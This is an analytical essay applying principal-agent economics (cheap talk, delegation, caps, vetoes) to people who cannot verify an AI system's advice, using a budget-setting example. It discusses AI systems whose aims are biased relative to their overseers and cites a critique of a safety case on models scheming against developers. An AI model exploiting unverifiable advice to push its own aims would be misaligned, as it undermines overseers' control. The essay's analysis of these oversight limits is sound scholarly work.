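# Delegation versus communication when a principal cannot verify AI advice

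## An informed adviser whose advice cannot be checked

People with the right to make a decision often know less about it than their advisers, who often want something slightly different. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. The person in charge can ask for advice and then choose, or can delegate the choice to the adviser. Advice from an interested party tends to be imprecise, which economists call a loss of information, while delegation leads to what they call a loss of control, because the adviser follows his own aims. Much of the oversight of artificial intelligence now has the same structure, with a person approving or rejecting the recommendations of a system that has read far more than she has.

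Suppose an official must set next year's budget for a public programme, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the most the treasury would allow). The right figure depends on several thousand case files that she cannot read, because there are too many and some are confidential. An AI system has read them all and recommends 0.7, with a paragraph of reasons. The official signs the budget and is accountable if the money runs short or is wasted. Human advisers have long posed the same problem. Liang, for instance, models a minister who depends on lower-ranking officials, who may want a larger budget than the work needs because it would give them more subordinates.

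The official is the principal, the party who holds the right to decide and bears the consequences. The AI system is the agent, the better informed party that recommends or decides. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) assigns the roles the same way, with the person who gives a chatbot a task as the principal and the chatbot acting on that person's behalf. The state is the fact on which the right decision depends, here the level of funding that the files would justify to a careful reader. Only the system has this information. The action is the funding figure the official signs.

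Bias, written b, is the distance between the action the agent wants and the action the principal would want with the same information. If an official favours 0.5 before reading the files but would favour 0.6 after reading them all, the system's bias is measured from 0.6.

The recommendation of 0.7 is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. The system can write 0.7 as easily as 0.4, the number commits nobody to anything, and the official cannot check it against the files. Cheap talk can still be worth hearing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that talk affects what people gain and lose once someone responds to it, and that a misled listener may make a mistake that also hurts the speaker. A system that wants a budget slightly above the official's ideal has nothing to gain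 from a message that leads her to sign a budget of 0.2.

Delegation means giving the agent the decision, so that the principal cannot overrule it. In the budget case, the finance software would take the system's number and release the money without giving the official a chance to intervene. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use the word in this strict sense. Delegation can still have limits. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, describe a principal who lets the agent choose from a set of decisions the principal has fixed. For example, the official might let the system set any figure up to 0.8.

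Such an arrangement rests on commitment, a promise that the party who makes it cannot later take back. An official who announces in January that she will sign whatever the system recommends has not committed if she can still change the number in March. For the adviser to commit, the system would have to follow a fixed rule for turning files into recommendations, and an outsider would have to confirm that it did. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) models advice from language models as cheap talk because these systems advise after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to an externally verified policy of this kind.

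Aghion and Tirole also distinguish between hard and soft information. The receiver can verify hard information immediately and at no cost, but she cannot verify soft information at all and has to treat it as "a pure suggestion". If the system reports that a signed contract already commits the programme to spending 0.2, and the official can open the contract, that part of its advice is hard. The remaining 0.5 is soft if it rests on the system's reading of files she cannot open.

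### The standard example in numbers

Most of the theory uses one worked case, the uniform-quadratic example. The state can be any number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The principal wants the action to equal the state. The agent wants it to equal the state plus b. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action and that party's ideal:

- principal's loss = (action − state)²
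- agent's loss = (action − state − b)²

If b = 0.1 and the state is 0.6, the official's ideal budget is 0.6 and the system's is 0.7. If she signs 0.6, her loss is zero and the system's is 0.01; at 0.7 the losses are reversed. Between 0.6 and 0.7, any change that helps one party hurts the other. Outside that range, moving closer to it reduces both losses, so both parties do better at 0.5 than at 0.3, and at 0.8 than at 1. Because the loss is the square of the miss, a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1, so the parties share an interest in avoiding large misses even though they disagree over small adjustments.

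Squared losses are also convenient because a principal who knows only roughly where the state lies does best by choosing the average of the values she still thinks possible, weighted by their probability. With no information, the official would sign 0.5. If she learned only that the state lay between 0.6 and 0.8, she would sign 0.7. The value of a message to her depends on how far it narrows that range.

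The example assumes that the agent observes the state exactly, that b is the same in every state, that there is one message and one decision, and that the principal cannot pay the agent according to results. It also assumes that both parties know b, which is the assumption that fits AI least well. An official may know that a division head always asks for a tenth too much, but she will seldom know as much about an AI system that a company recently trained. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation to an AI system as a choice the principal makes under this uncertainty, based on her beliefs about the system. The simple version with a known b is still the place to begin because it isolates the effect of a difference in aims.

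### Why overseers often cannot check AI advice

Whether information is hard or soft depends on who receives it. In the budget case, the contract is hard information for an official who has access to the archive but soft for a colleague who doesn't. Aghion and Tirole count information as hard only if the recipient can verify it immediately and at no cost, and much AI advice does not meet this strict standard.

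Sometimes the overseer lacks the data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues observe that language models increasingly advise people based on information those people do not see directly, as when a model recommends a next step from a private database record. The budget official is in this position because the files are confidential. A longer explanation would not help her, because the explanation and any quotations in it would come from the same system as the number, and she could not check them against the files.

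In other cases she could open every file but doesn't have time. The Government Internal Audit Agency, which belongs to the British Treasury, uses an AI tool to read and summarise annual opinion reports. According to UKAuthority's *Government Internal Audit Agency to further develop AI tech*, one person can now review 102 reports in the time a small team used to need for 13. The tool also picks out the passages it rates most relevant for a reviewer to read. But to find out whether it missed a more important passage, the reviewer would have to read the rest, which would cancel the time saved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme against their developers. It objects that AI systems may produce more output than people could realistically examine, and it lists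 time pressure among the known weaknesses of human oversight.

An overseer with the data and the time may still lack the skill to check advice. Checking an answer sometimes takes less skill than finding it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives the example of a student who cannot solve a differential equation but can test a proposed solution by substituting it back in. The paper argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful, such as modelling an ill-structured problem, have no such bounded test, so checking the work takes the full competence needed to do it. Setting a budget is closer to these tasks. The official can confirm that 0.7 lies between 0 and 1 and that the subtotals add up, but she cannot learn from either check whether the programme needs 0.7 or 0.6.

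People who lack a skill can also be unaware that they lack it. *Ascertaining Learning* describes students who sincerely say they follow material they cannot use, and infers that people who misjudge their own understanding will not reliably notice a plausible error in someone else's work. Hila adds that AI output can look competent without being accurate, which leaves the principal to check it. How hard this is depends on her knowledge of the subject and of AI. For systems that act as well as advise, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further, arguing that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors and that people need to supervise such systems while they run. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The argument from soft information makes only the narrower claim that a reviewer who has just the output may have nothing to compare it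 with.

### What bias means without intentions

The economic models assume that the agent has preferences. A trained system may have no real preferences, but the bias b does not require them. This bias is the difference between the budget the system would set if the decision were its own and the budget the official would set if she had read the same files. If the system's budget is consistently higher by 0.1, its bias is 0.1. Hila takes a similar view of what economists call defection, an agent's departure from the principal's objectives. In an AI system, defection is more a disposition than an intention, and it depends on the training data and the successive stages of training.

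Developers can produce such a gap by training a system towards a target that only partly matches the user's interest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention recommender systems that optimise for engagement and sales assistants that optimise for purchases. A budget system could also acquire an upward bias without anyone intending it, if it were trained on past budgets that departments had padded. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a less visible route, in which users may mistake a language model's value-laden advice for neutral information and so unknowingly import the model's values into their own decisions. The budget system might give more weight to long waiting lists than the official would, and she would see only the 0.7.

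An undefined term in a prompt can bias an AI's advice. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, set out to end grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities. Bloomberg (2026) reported that a former DOGE employee later testified that he had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), that his prompts did not define the term, and that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The results went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's staff, and more than 1,400 grants were terminated. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the terminations as unconstitutional and found that DOGE officials had no authority to direct them. If ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" more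 broadly or narrowly than the responsible officials would have, its advice was biased even without any preference about the grants, and the employee had no way to measure that bias.

Bias in this sense is separate from error. A system that misreads files at random, too high as often as too low, is inaccurate but unbiased. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* similarly distinguishes an agent that shares the principal's values but holds different beliefs from one whose values differ. Better data may correct an agent's beliefs without changing its values. But the official cannot tell from a single recommendation of 0.7 whether the system's beliefs or its values differ from hers.

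The behavioural definition does not specify how the system reports what it knows. In the cheap-talk models, the agent chooses its message to influence the principal's action and expects her to discount what she hears. A trained system with a gap of 0.1 might do the same, or it might simply state the number that its training produces. This difference determines how much the official can learn from the message if she is taking advice, but it does not matter if she has delegated the decision, because then only the final figure counts.

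### Where the models come from, and two questions

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977 and developed it in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied the opposite case, in which the principal listens to an adviser but makes the decision herself. They found that a biased adviser in effect reports only a range in which the state lies. Aghion and Tirole then separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein compared delegation with communication directly and concluded that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

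All four lines of work concern people and organisations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) is among the recent papers that apply Aghion and Tirole's and Dessein's arguments to AI decision support. Applying them to AI makes it less clear what counts as delegating. On paper, the budget official has delegated nothing. However, Farrell and Rabin describe an employer who assigns a job according to what the applicant says about her own ability, and they remark that this employer "effectively delegates" the choice to the applicant. The employer in their example loses nothing, because both sides want the same assignment, but an official who signs every number from a biased system does lose something, and the decision is still legally hers.

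An overseer who cannot check an AI system's recommendations may in effect delegate the decision to it while keeping the right to decide. When does this happen, and what kind of checking would undo it?

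## Asking for advice compared with handing over the decision

An official who takes advice decides with less information than the system has. If she delegates, every budget is b higher than the one she would have chosen with the same information. Delegating leaves her worse off than taking advice if the second loss is larger than the first, and the uniform-quadratic example gives an exact figure for each. The loss under delegation is easy to find. The loss under advice takes longer because it depends on how much a biased adviser can credibly convey, which Crawford and Sobel worked out in 1982.

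### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the official takes every recommendation as a truthful report of the state and signs that figure. With b = 0.1 and a state of 0.6, the system's ideal budget is 0.7, so it does best to report 0.7. The official knows b, so she starts subtracting 0.1 from each report. The system then has to report 0.8 to get a budget of 0.7. If she subtracts 0.2, it reports 0.9. Whatever she subtracts, the system gains by overstating the state by 0.1 more than that. Once the reports reach the top of the scale, states of 0.8 and 0.9 produce the same message, so she can no longer tell them apart.

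If a system reported its own ideal figure regardless of the discount, she could subtract 0.1 every time and lose nothing.

Economists look for an equilibrium, which here means a rule for reporting and a rule for responding such that neither party would gain by changing its own rule alone. Fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium for any b above zero. If the official took every report as true, the system would prefer to report 0.7 when the state is 0.6.

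### Why the adviser can name only an interval

Take any two budgets that the official might sign after hearing advice, a lower one u and a higher one v. The system prefers whichever is closer to its ideal, the state plus b. It therefore prefers v whenever the state plus b lies above the halfway point between the two, and u whenever it lies below. The states that lead to u all lie below the states that lead to v, and at the dividing state the system is indifferent:

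- dividing state + b = (u + v)/2

The official doesn't see the state, so when she hears the message that leads to u, she signs the average of the states that could have produced that message. This means u cannot be higher than the dividing state, and substituting that into the equation gives v − u ≥ 2b. Any two budgets that advice can produce must therefore lie at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. The system can tell the official only which of a few intervals contains the state.

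The wording of the message makes no difference. If the system sends 0.7, 0.9 and "a generous settlement" from the same set of states, the official will respond to all three in the same way. Crawford and Sobel proved that such equilibria exist for a much wider class of preferences and probabilities than the uniform-quadratic example. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct one, which confirmed the theorem.

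### How long the intervals are

Let the intervals meet at cut-off points a₁, a₂ and so on, with a₀ = 0 at the bottom and a_N = 1 at the top, where N is the number of intervals. An official who learns that the state lies between two neighbouring cut-offs signs the midpoint. At each cut-off the system must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, since otherwise it would gain by sending the wrong message in states just to one side. Its ideal at the cut-off must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

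- aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying both sides by 4 and collecting terms gives a rule for the lengths:

- (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If two neighbouring intervals had the same length, the system would prefer the higher message when the state is at the cut-off, because its ideal budget is b above the cut-off. To remove that preference, the higher message must lead to a higher budget, which requires it to cover a longer interval. Advice from an adviser with an upward bias therefore becomes less precise as the recommended figure rises.

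With b = 0.1, the official can learn only whether the state is below or above 0.3. The two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, which differ by 4b. She signs the midpoint of the interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. At a state of exactly 0.3, the system's ideal is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A recommendation of 0.7 falls in the upper interval, so she signs 0.65. This is close to the correct figure if the state is 0.6, but she would sign the same figure if it were 0.95.

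To find the largest possible N, let x be the length of the first interval. The lengths must add up to 1:

- Nx + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since x must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up. With b = 0.1, three intervals would need 2 × 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so there can be at most two. At b = 0.25, the first of two intervals would have zero length, so advice conveys no information for any b of 0.25 or more.

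There is also a less informative equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one. In the one-interval equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, the official ignores what the system writes, so the system has no reason to write anything informative. The comparison with delegation normally uses the equilibrium with the most intervals, which is the most favourable to advice.

### The two losses side by side

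An official who knows only that the state lies in an interval of length l, and signs the midpoint, has an average squared miss of l²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability l, so the interval contributes l³/12 to her expected loss. Adding up the contributions of N intervals, each 4b longer than the last, gives the first of these formulas:

- expected loss under advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3
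- expected loss under delegation = b²

The first term under advice is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. Under delegation, every budget differs from her ideal by exactly b. The b² figure assumes, as the standard example does, that the agent can choose a budget above 1. Capping the budget at 1 would lower the loss slightly, to 0.0093 when b = 0.1.

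| b | Largest N | Interval lengths | Loss under advice | Loss under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In this example, delegation gives the official a smaller average loss than asking for advice whenever advice can convey any information. With two intervals, the second term of the advice formula equals b², which is the whole loss under delegation, and the first term adds 1/48. With three or more intervals, the second term alone exceeds b². When b is 0.25 or more, an official who keeps the decision learns nothing from advice, signs 0.5 and loses 1/12 on average. Delegation still gives a smaller loss until b² reaches 1/12, at a b of about 0.289. She should keep the decision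 only when b is above this point, where she gets no useful advice.

The ratio of the loss from advice to the loss from delegation is largest when the bias is small. For small b, N² is close to 1/(2b), so the two terms in the loss from advice are each about b/6 and total about b/3, while the loss from delegation is b². At b = 0.01, the official loses 0.0033 by taking advice and 0.0001 by delegating, a ratio of 33 to 1. Reducing the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the loss from delegation by a factor of 100 but the loss from advice by a factor of only about 9. Improving the system's alignment with the official would therefore strengthen the case for delegating to it.

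This result also holds if each party's loss is the plain distance from its ideal rather than the square of that distance. The intervals stay the same, and at b = 0.1 the official's average miss is 0.145 under advice and 0.1 under delegation. The value of b above which she should stop delegating falls from 0.289 to 0.25.

Imprecise advice also hurts the adviser. When the agent only advises, its expected loss is the principal's plus b², or 0.0408 at b = 0.1. If the agent could commit to honest reports and the principal believed it, her decision would match the state every time, and the agent's loss would fall to 0.01. Both would gain, but in each state the agent would do better by breaking the commitment.

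### Dessein's general result

Dessein proved that delegation beats advice well beyond the uniform-quadratic case, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the worked example, where the state is spread evenly between 0 and 1, her uncertainty can be measured by the state's standard deviation, which is 1/√12, or 0.289. Delegation no longer beats advice once the bias reaches this value.

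Because Dessein's condition compares the system's bias with the official's uncertainty, it can favour delegating to a system in an unfamiliar programme but not to the same system in a routine one. Suppose the official already knows from earlier years that the right budget lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Her uncertainty is a fifth of what it was, so the largest bias she should accept under delegation is also a fifth as large, about 0.058. A system with a bias of 0.1 is now too biased to delegate to. If she approved a budget of 0.6 without consulting it, she would lose 0.0033 on average, a third of what she would lose by delegating.

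The principal weighs the loss of control from delegating against the loss of information from asking for advice. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) attributes the result to bias distorting communication by an order of magnitude more than it distorts a delegated decision. The formulas show the same difference, with a loss of b/3 under advice and b² under delegation. A delegated decision is wrong by a small constant amount, whereas the errors under advice vary with the state and can be large. With b = 0.1, the budget set after advice misses the official's ideal by as much as 0.35 when the state is at the top of the scale.

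How much this matters depends on how strongly the principal dislikes large errors. An earlier version of Dessein's paper, from 2000, lists her risk aversion among the factors that determine the benefits of delegation, along with her uncertainty and how closely her aims match the agent's. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) write that when objectives differ considerably, a decision-maker may keep authority and accept noisy communication to avoid losing control. In the uniform-quadratic example, this communication would carry no information, because any bias large enough to rule out delegation also makes advice worthless.

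Like the worked example, Dessein's argument assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias and that the agent sees the whole state. It also assumes that the principal has no private information. If the bias varies with facts that only the agent sees, communication can become more informative, and either communication or delegation can be better. Other economists have relaxed these assumptions, and some found that asking for advice was better than delegating.

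### When the adviser chooses what to learn

An adviser often has to choose what to investigate before giving advice. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) shows that this choice can reverse Dessein's ranking. In its model, a decision-maker and an expert agree on the status quo, but new information may call for a change. Each party's ideal change is a different unknown number. The two numbers have the same variance and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, so the parties' interests partly overlap. The expert chooses how precisely to learn each number and can do so without effort or expense. The decision-maker sees what the expert studied but not what he found.

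If she delegates, the expert learns his own ideal change perfectly and carries it out. Suppose the variance is 1, so that her expected loss from keeping the status quo is 1. Her expected loss under delegation is then 2(1 − ρ).

If she keeps the decision and the expert knows only his own ideal, she discounts what he tells her and much of his knowledge goes unused, which is the problem Crawford and Sobel described. He does just as well for himself by learning her ideal perfectly and his own only roughly, mixing the two so that his best guess at his own ideal is an unbiased guide to hers. He then has no reason to exaggerate, and she can follow his advice exactly. Her expected loss is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their interests. This is half her expected loss under delegation, for any ρ.

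With ρ = 0.8, her loss is 0.40 if she delegates and 0.20 if she takes advice. If the expert had studied only his own ideal in both cases, her loss with advice would have been 0.47, and delegation would have been better. With his information fixed in this way, delegation is better when ρ is above 2/3 and advice is better when ρ is below it, much as Dessein's result would suggest. The complete reversal occurs because the expert can choose what he studies and wants to be heard.

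Large revisions of the status quo also have to be fairly likely. Deimen and Szalay work mainly with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle and thicker tails than the bell curve. With this distribution, the expert is indifferent between the balanced mix and studying only his own ideal, and they assume that he picks what the decision-maker prefers. With still thicker tails, he strictly prefers the balanced mix. With a uniform distribution, he no longer has an incentive to choose it. Two messages, one for "up" and one for "down", then convey 75 per cent of what he knows, compared with 50 per cent in the Laplace case. He loses so little when the decision-maker discounts his advice that he studies his own interests anyway.

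The decision-maker must also be able to see what the expert studied. If he could keep that choice secret, he would have no reason to look into her interests, and advice would work badly. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose requests for files the firm can monitor. The budget official could ask for a similar log of the files her system opened, but she would learn little from it about which facts the system weighed. Deimen and Szalay also discuss Argenziano and colleagues (2016), who found that an expert gathers more information when he will have to report than when he will decide, even if he gathers it in secret.

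The timing of the decision-maker's choice also matters. In the main model, she chooses between advice and delegation before the expert starts work. If she waits until she has seen what he studied, an expert whose interests are close to hers (ρ above 2/3) studies only his own ideal, and she delegates to him anyway. With ρ = 0.5, he learns just enough about her ideal to leave her indifferent between delegating and taking advice, and she delegates. Her loss is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 if she had committed to taking advice at the outset and 1 if she had committed to delegating.

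### When the adviser sees only part of the state

The budget system has read the case files, but the right budget may also depend on next year's prices or on a court ruling that nobody can foresee. In *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014) study an adviser who knows only some of the relevant factors. They find that the remaining uncertainty can make his advice worse or better, and can even make full honesty possible, depending on a quantity they call the effective bias.

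An unseen factor can remove the system's reason to exaggerate. Suppose that for any given caseload the system's ideal budget is 0.1 above the official's, but its allowance for rising prices is on average 0.1 below hers. With squared losses, only the average matters to each party when neither can see the price rise. The two differences cancel, so given what the system knows, its best figure is the one she would choose, and she can take its advice at face value. If the average gap in their price allowances were not 0.1, a bias would remain.

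Agastya and colleagues conclude that giving authority to the informed party may be a mistake. The result holds for squared losses, and for other losses if the unseen part of the state is symmetrically distributed. However close the parties' preferences are, one cannot say in general whether the principal does better to delegate or to keep authority. Dessein's result therefore does not mean that a principal can safely delegate once she has confirmed that the bias is small. She also has to consider how much of the problem the adviser sees. An AI system that has read every file in an archive may still miss a consideration that the files don't mention.

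### What people do in the laboratory

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, tested the choice between advice and delegation with people as both principal and agent. The uninformed principal either handed the whole decision to the informed agent or kept it and received a cheap-talk message. The game had two possible states and two versions. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, describe the payoffs in more detail.

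In the first game, the principal had four actions. One was the agent's favourite in both states and the principal's least favourite. The principal and the agent agreed about the other three. An agent with full control would take the first action and harm the principal, but an agent who could only advise had no reason to lie, since the principal would never choose it. In theory, the principal should therefore do better by keeping authority. Principals almost always kept it, and agents told the truth.

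The second game dropped the harmful action and changed the agent's preferences over the remaining three, so that the parties agreed in one state and disagreed in the other. The agent gained by always reporting the state where they agreed, which in theory made the message uninformative and delegation the better choice. Principals delegated significantly more often than they kept the decision, but a non-negligible fraction still kept it, and some agents revealed information that a fully strategic player would have hidden.

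Lai and Lim explain this reluctance with a level-k model, in which each player reasons only a limited number of steps about what the other will do. A principal who thinks the agent is less than fully strategic expects to learn something from his message, so she keeps the decision. That belief was consistent with how agents played in the experiment. The experiment supports the theory's prediction about which game should produce more delegation, but Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out that it doesn't isolate the effect of bias, because the second game changed both the available actions and the agent's preferences.

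Their own experiment, run in Amsterdam with 466 participants, kept the actions and payoffs fixed and varied how often the parties disagreed. A manager had to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four states applied. Each cell below gives the manager's payoff in points, followed by the worker's.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
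| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager and the worker agree on the best project in the first three states and want opposite things in state 4. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof made state 4 occur with a probability of 25, 40 or 60 per cent. Even when managers could also limit which projects a worker was allowed to pick, they kept the decision in 63, 65 and 71 per cent of cases respectively. In sessions where full delegation was the only alternative, they kept it in 85 per cent of cases when state 4 had a probability of 40 per cent, and in 94 per cent when it had a probability of 60 per cent. This caution was sensible because, at 40 per cent, a fully strategic worker who was free to pick any project would earn the manager 60 points on average, while she could get 64 by always choosing A.

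Workers mostly told the truth in states 1 to 3. In state 4, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases. When conflict was most likely, the association between the true state and the worker's message was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, although theory predicted that messages would carry no information. Even so, managers in that treatment earned less than they would have by choosing A every time, whether they took advice or delegated. When the probability of conflict was 40 per cent, taking advice improved managers' earnings significantly more than delegating did. The difference was not significant in the other two treatments.

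The Amsterdam game also has an equilibrium in which the manager randomises her response to advice. This cannot happen in the uniform-quadratic example, where she always has a single best response to what she hears. When the worker recommends C in the Amsterdam game, the manager chooses it with a probability of 7/11 and otherwise chooses A. A worker in state 4 who asks for C therefore risks getting A, his worst project, so he sometimes recommends the compromise B instead. With a 40 per cent chance of conflict, the payoffs imply that the manager earns about 75 points in this equilibrium, compared with 70 under the best form of delegation. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found that workers' messages broadly resembled this equilibrium, though the frequencies did not match it closely.

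### The promise not to overrule

The b² figure holds only if the principal cannot take the decision back after delegating. Suppose the budget official delegates and the system sets 0.7. She knows that it always chooses the state plus 0.1, so she infers that the state is 0.6 and wants to change the budget to 0.6. If she can do so, the system's choice is only a message. A system that anticipates the correction will inflate the figure, and the official will discount it. She will then learn only which interval contains the state, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. At b = 0.1, the power to correct the budget therefore roughly triples her expected loss, from 0.01 to 0.0308.

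The same temptation arises in the Amsterdam game, which has only four states. When conflict has a probability of 25 per cent, the states are equally likely. A worker who is free to decide chooses C in states 3 and 4, and the manager earns 72.5 points on average. If she could reconsider after seeing him choose C, she would know only that the state was 3 or 4. Project C would then be worth 55 points to her on average and project A 60, so she would overrule him. A worker who expects to be overruled changes his message. If the manager responds predictably to advice, she can earn at most 67.5 points. She earns more by delegating because it commits her to accept a choice she would otherwise reverse.

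An overseer of an AI system rarely gives up the power to overrule it. The formula for delegation then applies only if something else keeps her from intervening, such as a rule she cannot change or having no information to act on.

A principal can also commit partially, by keeping the decision but restricting in advance the actions she can choose from after hearing the agent. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) find that this improves the agent's communication and can leave the principal better off than delegating. Each action in the restricted set is closer to the agent's preference than she would like, so after hearing the report she would rather choose something outside the set.

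The uniform-quadratic example illustrates this at b = 0.25, where ordinary advice conveys no information and leaves the official with an expected loss of 0.0833, compared with 0.0625 under delegation. Suppose she binds herself to sign either 0.31 or 0.69. The system prefers the higher figure whenever the state is above 0.25, and it can report this truthfully because she also prefers 0.69 to 0.31 when she learns that the state is above 0.25. Her expected loss falls to about 0.048. But when the system reports a state below 0.25, she has to sign 0.31 even though her ideal budget is 0.125 on average. If she could sign 0.125 instead, the system would stop reporting low states truthfully.

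## Limits, vetoes and intermediaries

Few organisations hand over a decision without conditions. A finance department may set a spending limit, or a board may keep the right to reject a proposal. Each arrangement between pure advice and full delegation depends on a promise by the principal, who gains only if the agent believes she will keep it.

### Caps on what the agent may choose

Suppose the official promises to release any figure the system picks up to a cap c, and nothing above it. The system picks its ideal, the state plus b, whenever that lies below the cap, and otherwise picks the cap. She loses b² in the first case and the squared distance between the state and the cap in the second. Averaged over all states, this gives:

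- expected loss with a cap = (c − b) × b² + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. Substituting that value gives:

- expected loss with the best cap = b² − 4b³/3

With b = 0.12, the best cap is 0.88, which reduces the loss from 0.0144 under full delegation to 0.0121. The cap binds when the state is above 0.76. States between 0.76 and 1 average 0.88, so the cap is the figure the official would sign if she knew only that the state was above 0.76.

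The loss rises with b until it reaches 1/12 at b = 0.5, where the cap is also 0.5. The system then always chooses the cap, which is the budget the official would have signed with no information. Capped delegation is therefore never worse than deciding uninformed for any b up to 0.5, whereas full delegation is worse once b exceeds 0.289.

Holmström showed that a single unbroken range is the best set of permitted actions in this example. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) explains why gaps in that range are harmful. If the official also banned everything between 0.4 and 0.6, a system that would have chosen 0.45 would choose 0.4 instead, and one that would have chosen 0.55 would choose 0.6. The average overshoot would stay the same, but the misses would vary more, which makes both parties worse off when the loss is the square of the miss.

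Spending limits on AI agents that make purchases work like this cap. The official needs to know b to set the best cap, but a rough guess can be enough to improve on unlimited delegation. In the example, any cap above 1 − 2b does so, which means a cap of 0.88 helps against any bias above 0.06. If the bias is only 0.02, the same cap raises her loss from 0.0004 to 0.0009, because it blocks large budgets that the files would justify.

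The assumption of a single decision is more doubtful. An AI agent that places many orders can keep each one under the limit and still overspend, unless the limit applies to the total. As with full delegation, the official must also not overrule any figure within the limit. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that any boss can commit herself to this, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Software that pays out immediately may make the commitment more credible, as long as the money is hard to recover.

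### The right to refuse

With a veto, the principal limits herself to choosing between the agent's proposal and a fixed default. Mylovanov's example is the British parliament's negative procedure, under which a minister's legislation takes effect unless parliament rejects it within 40 days.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation, even though it lets her stop bad choices, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Suppose b = 0.12 and a refusal leaves last year's budget of 0.3 in place. If the state is 0.35, the system's preferred budget is 0.47. If it proposed 0.47, the official would infer that the state is 0.35 and refuse, because 0.3 is closer to her ideal. The system therefore proposes 0.54 in every state from 0.30 to 0.54. The official then knows only that the state is somewhere in that range, with an average of 0.42. That average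 is as far from 0.3 as from 0.54, so she has no reason to refuse.

*Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) characterises all the equilibria of the veto game and identifies the most informative one. With these numbers, the most informative equilibrium has the following outcomes.

| State | Budget | Distance from the official's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | State + 0.12 | 0.12 |
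| 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.12 |
| 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 to 0.24 |
| 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Above 0.66 | State + 0.12 | 0.12 |

Compared with full delegation, the veto helps reliably only when the state is between 0.18 and 0.30. With the veto, the expected loss is b² + 4b³/3, or 0.0167, for any default between b and 1 − 3b. The veto therefore raises the loss from full delegation by as much as the best cap would lower it. Lubensky and Schmidbauer also describe a less informative equilibrium in which the official rejects every proposal above 0.88. Her loss is b², the same as under full delegation, but this equilibrium requires her to treat an unexpected proposal of 0.95 as a sign that the right budget is 0.3.

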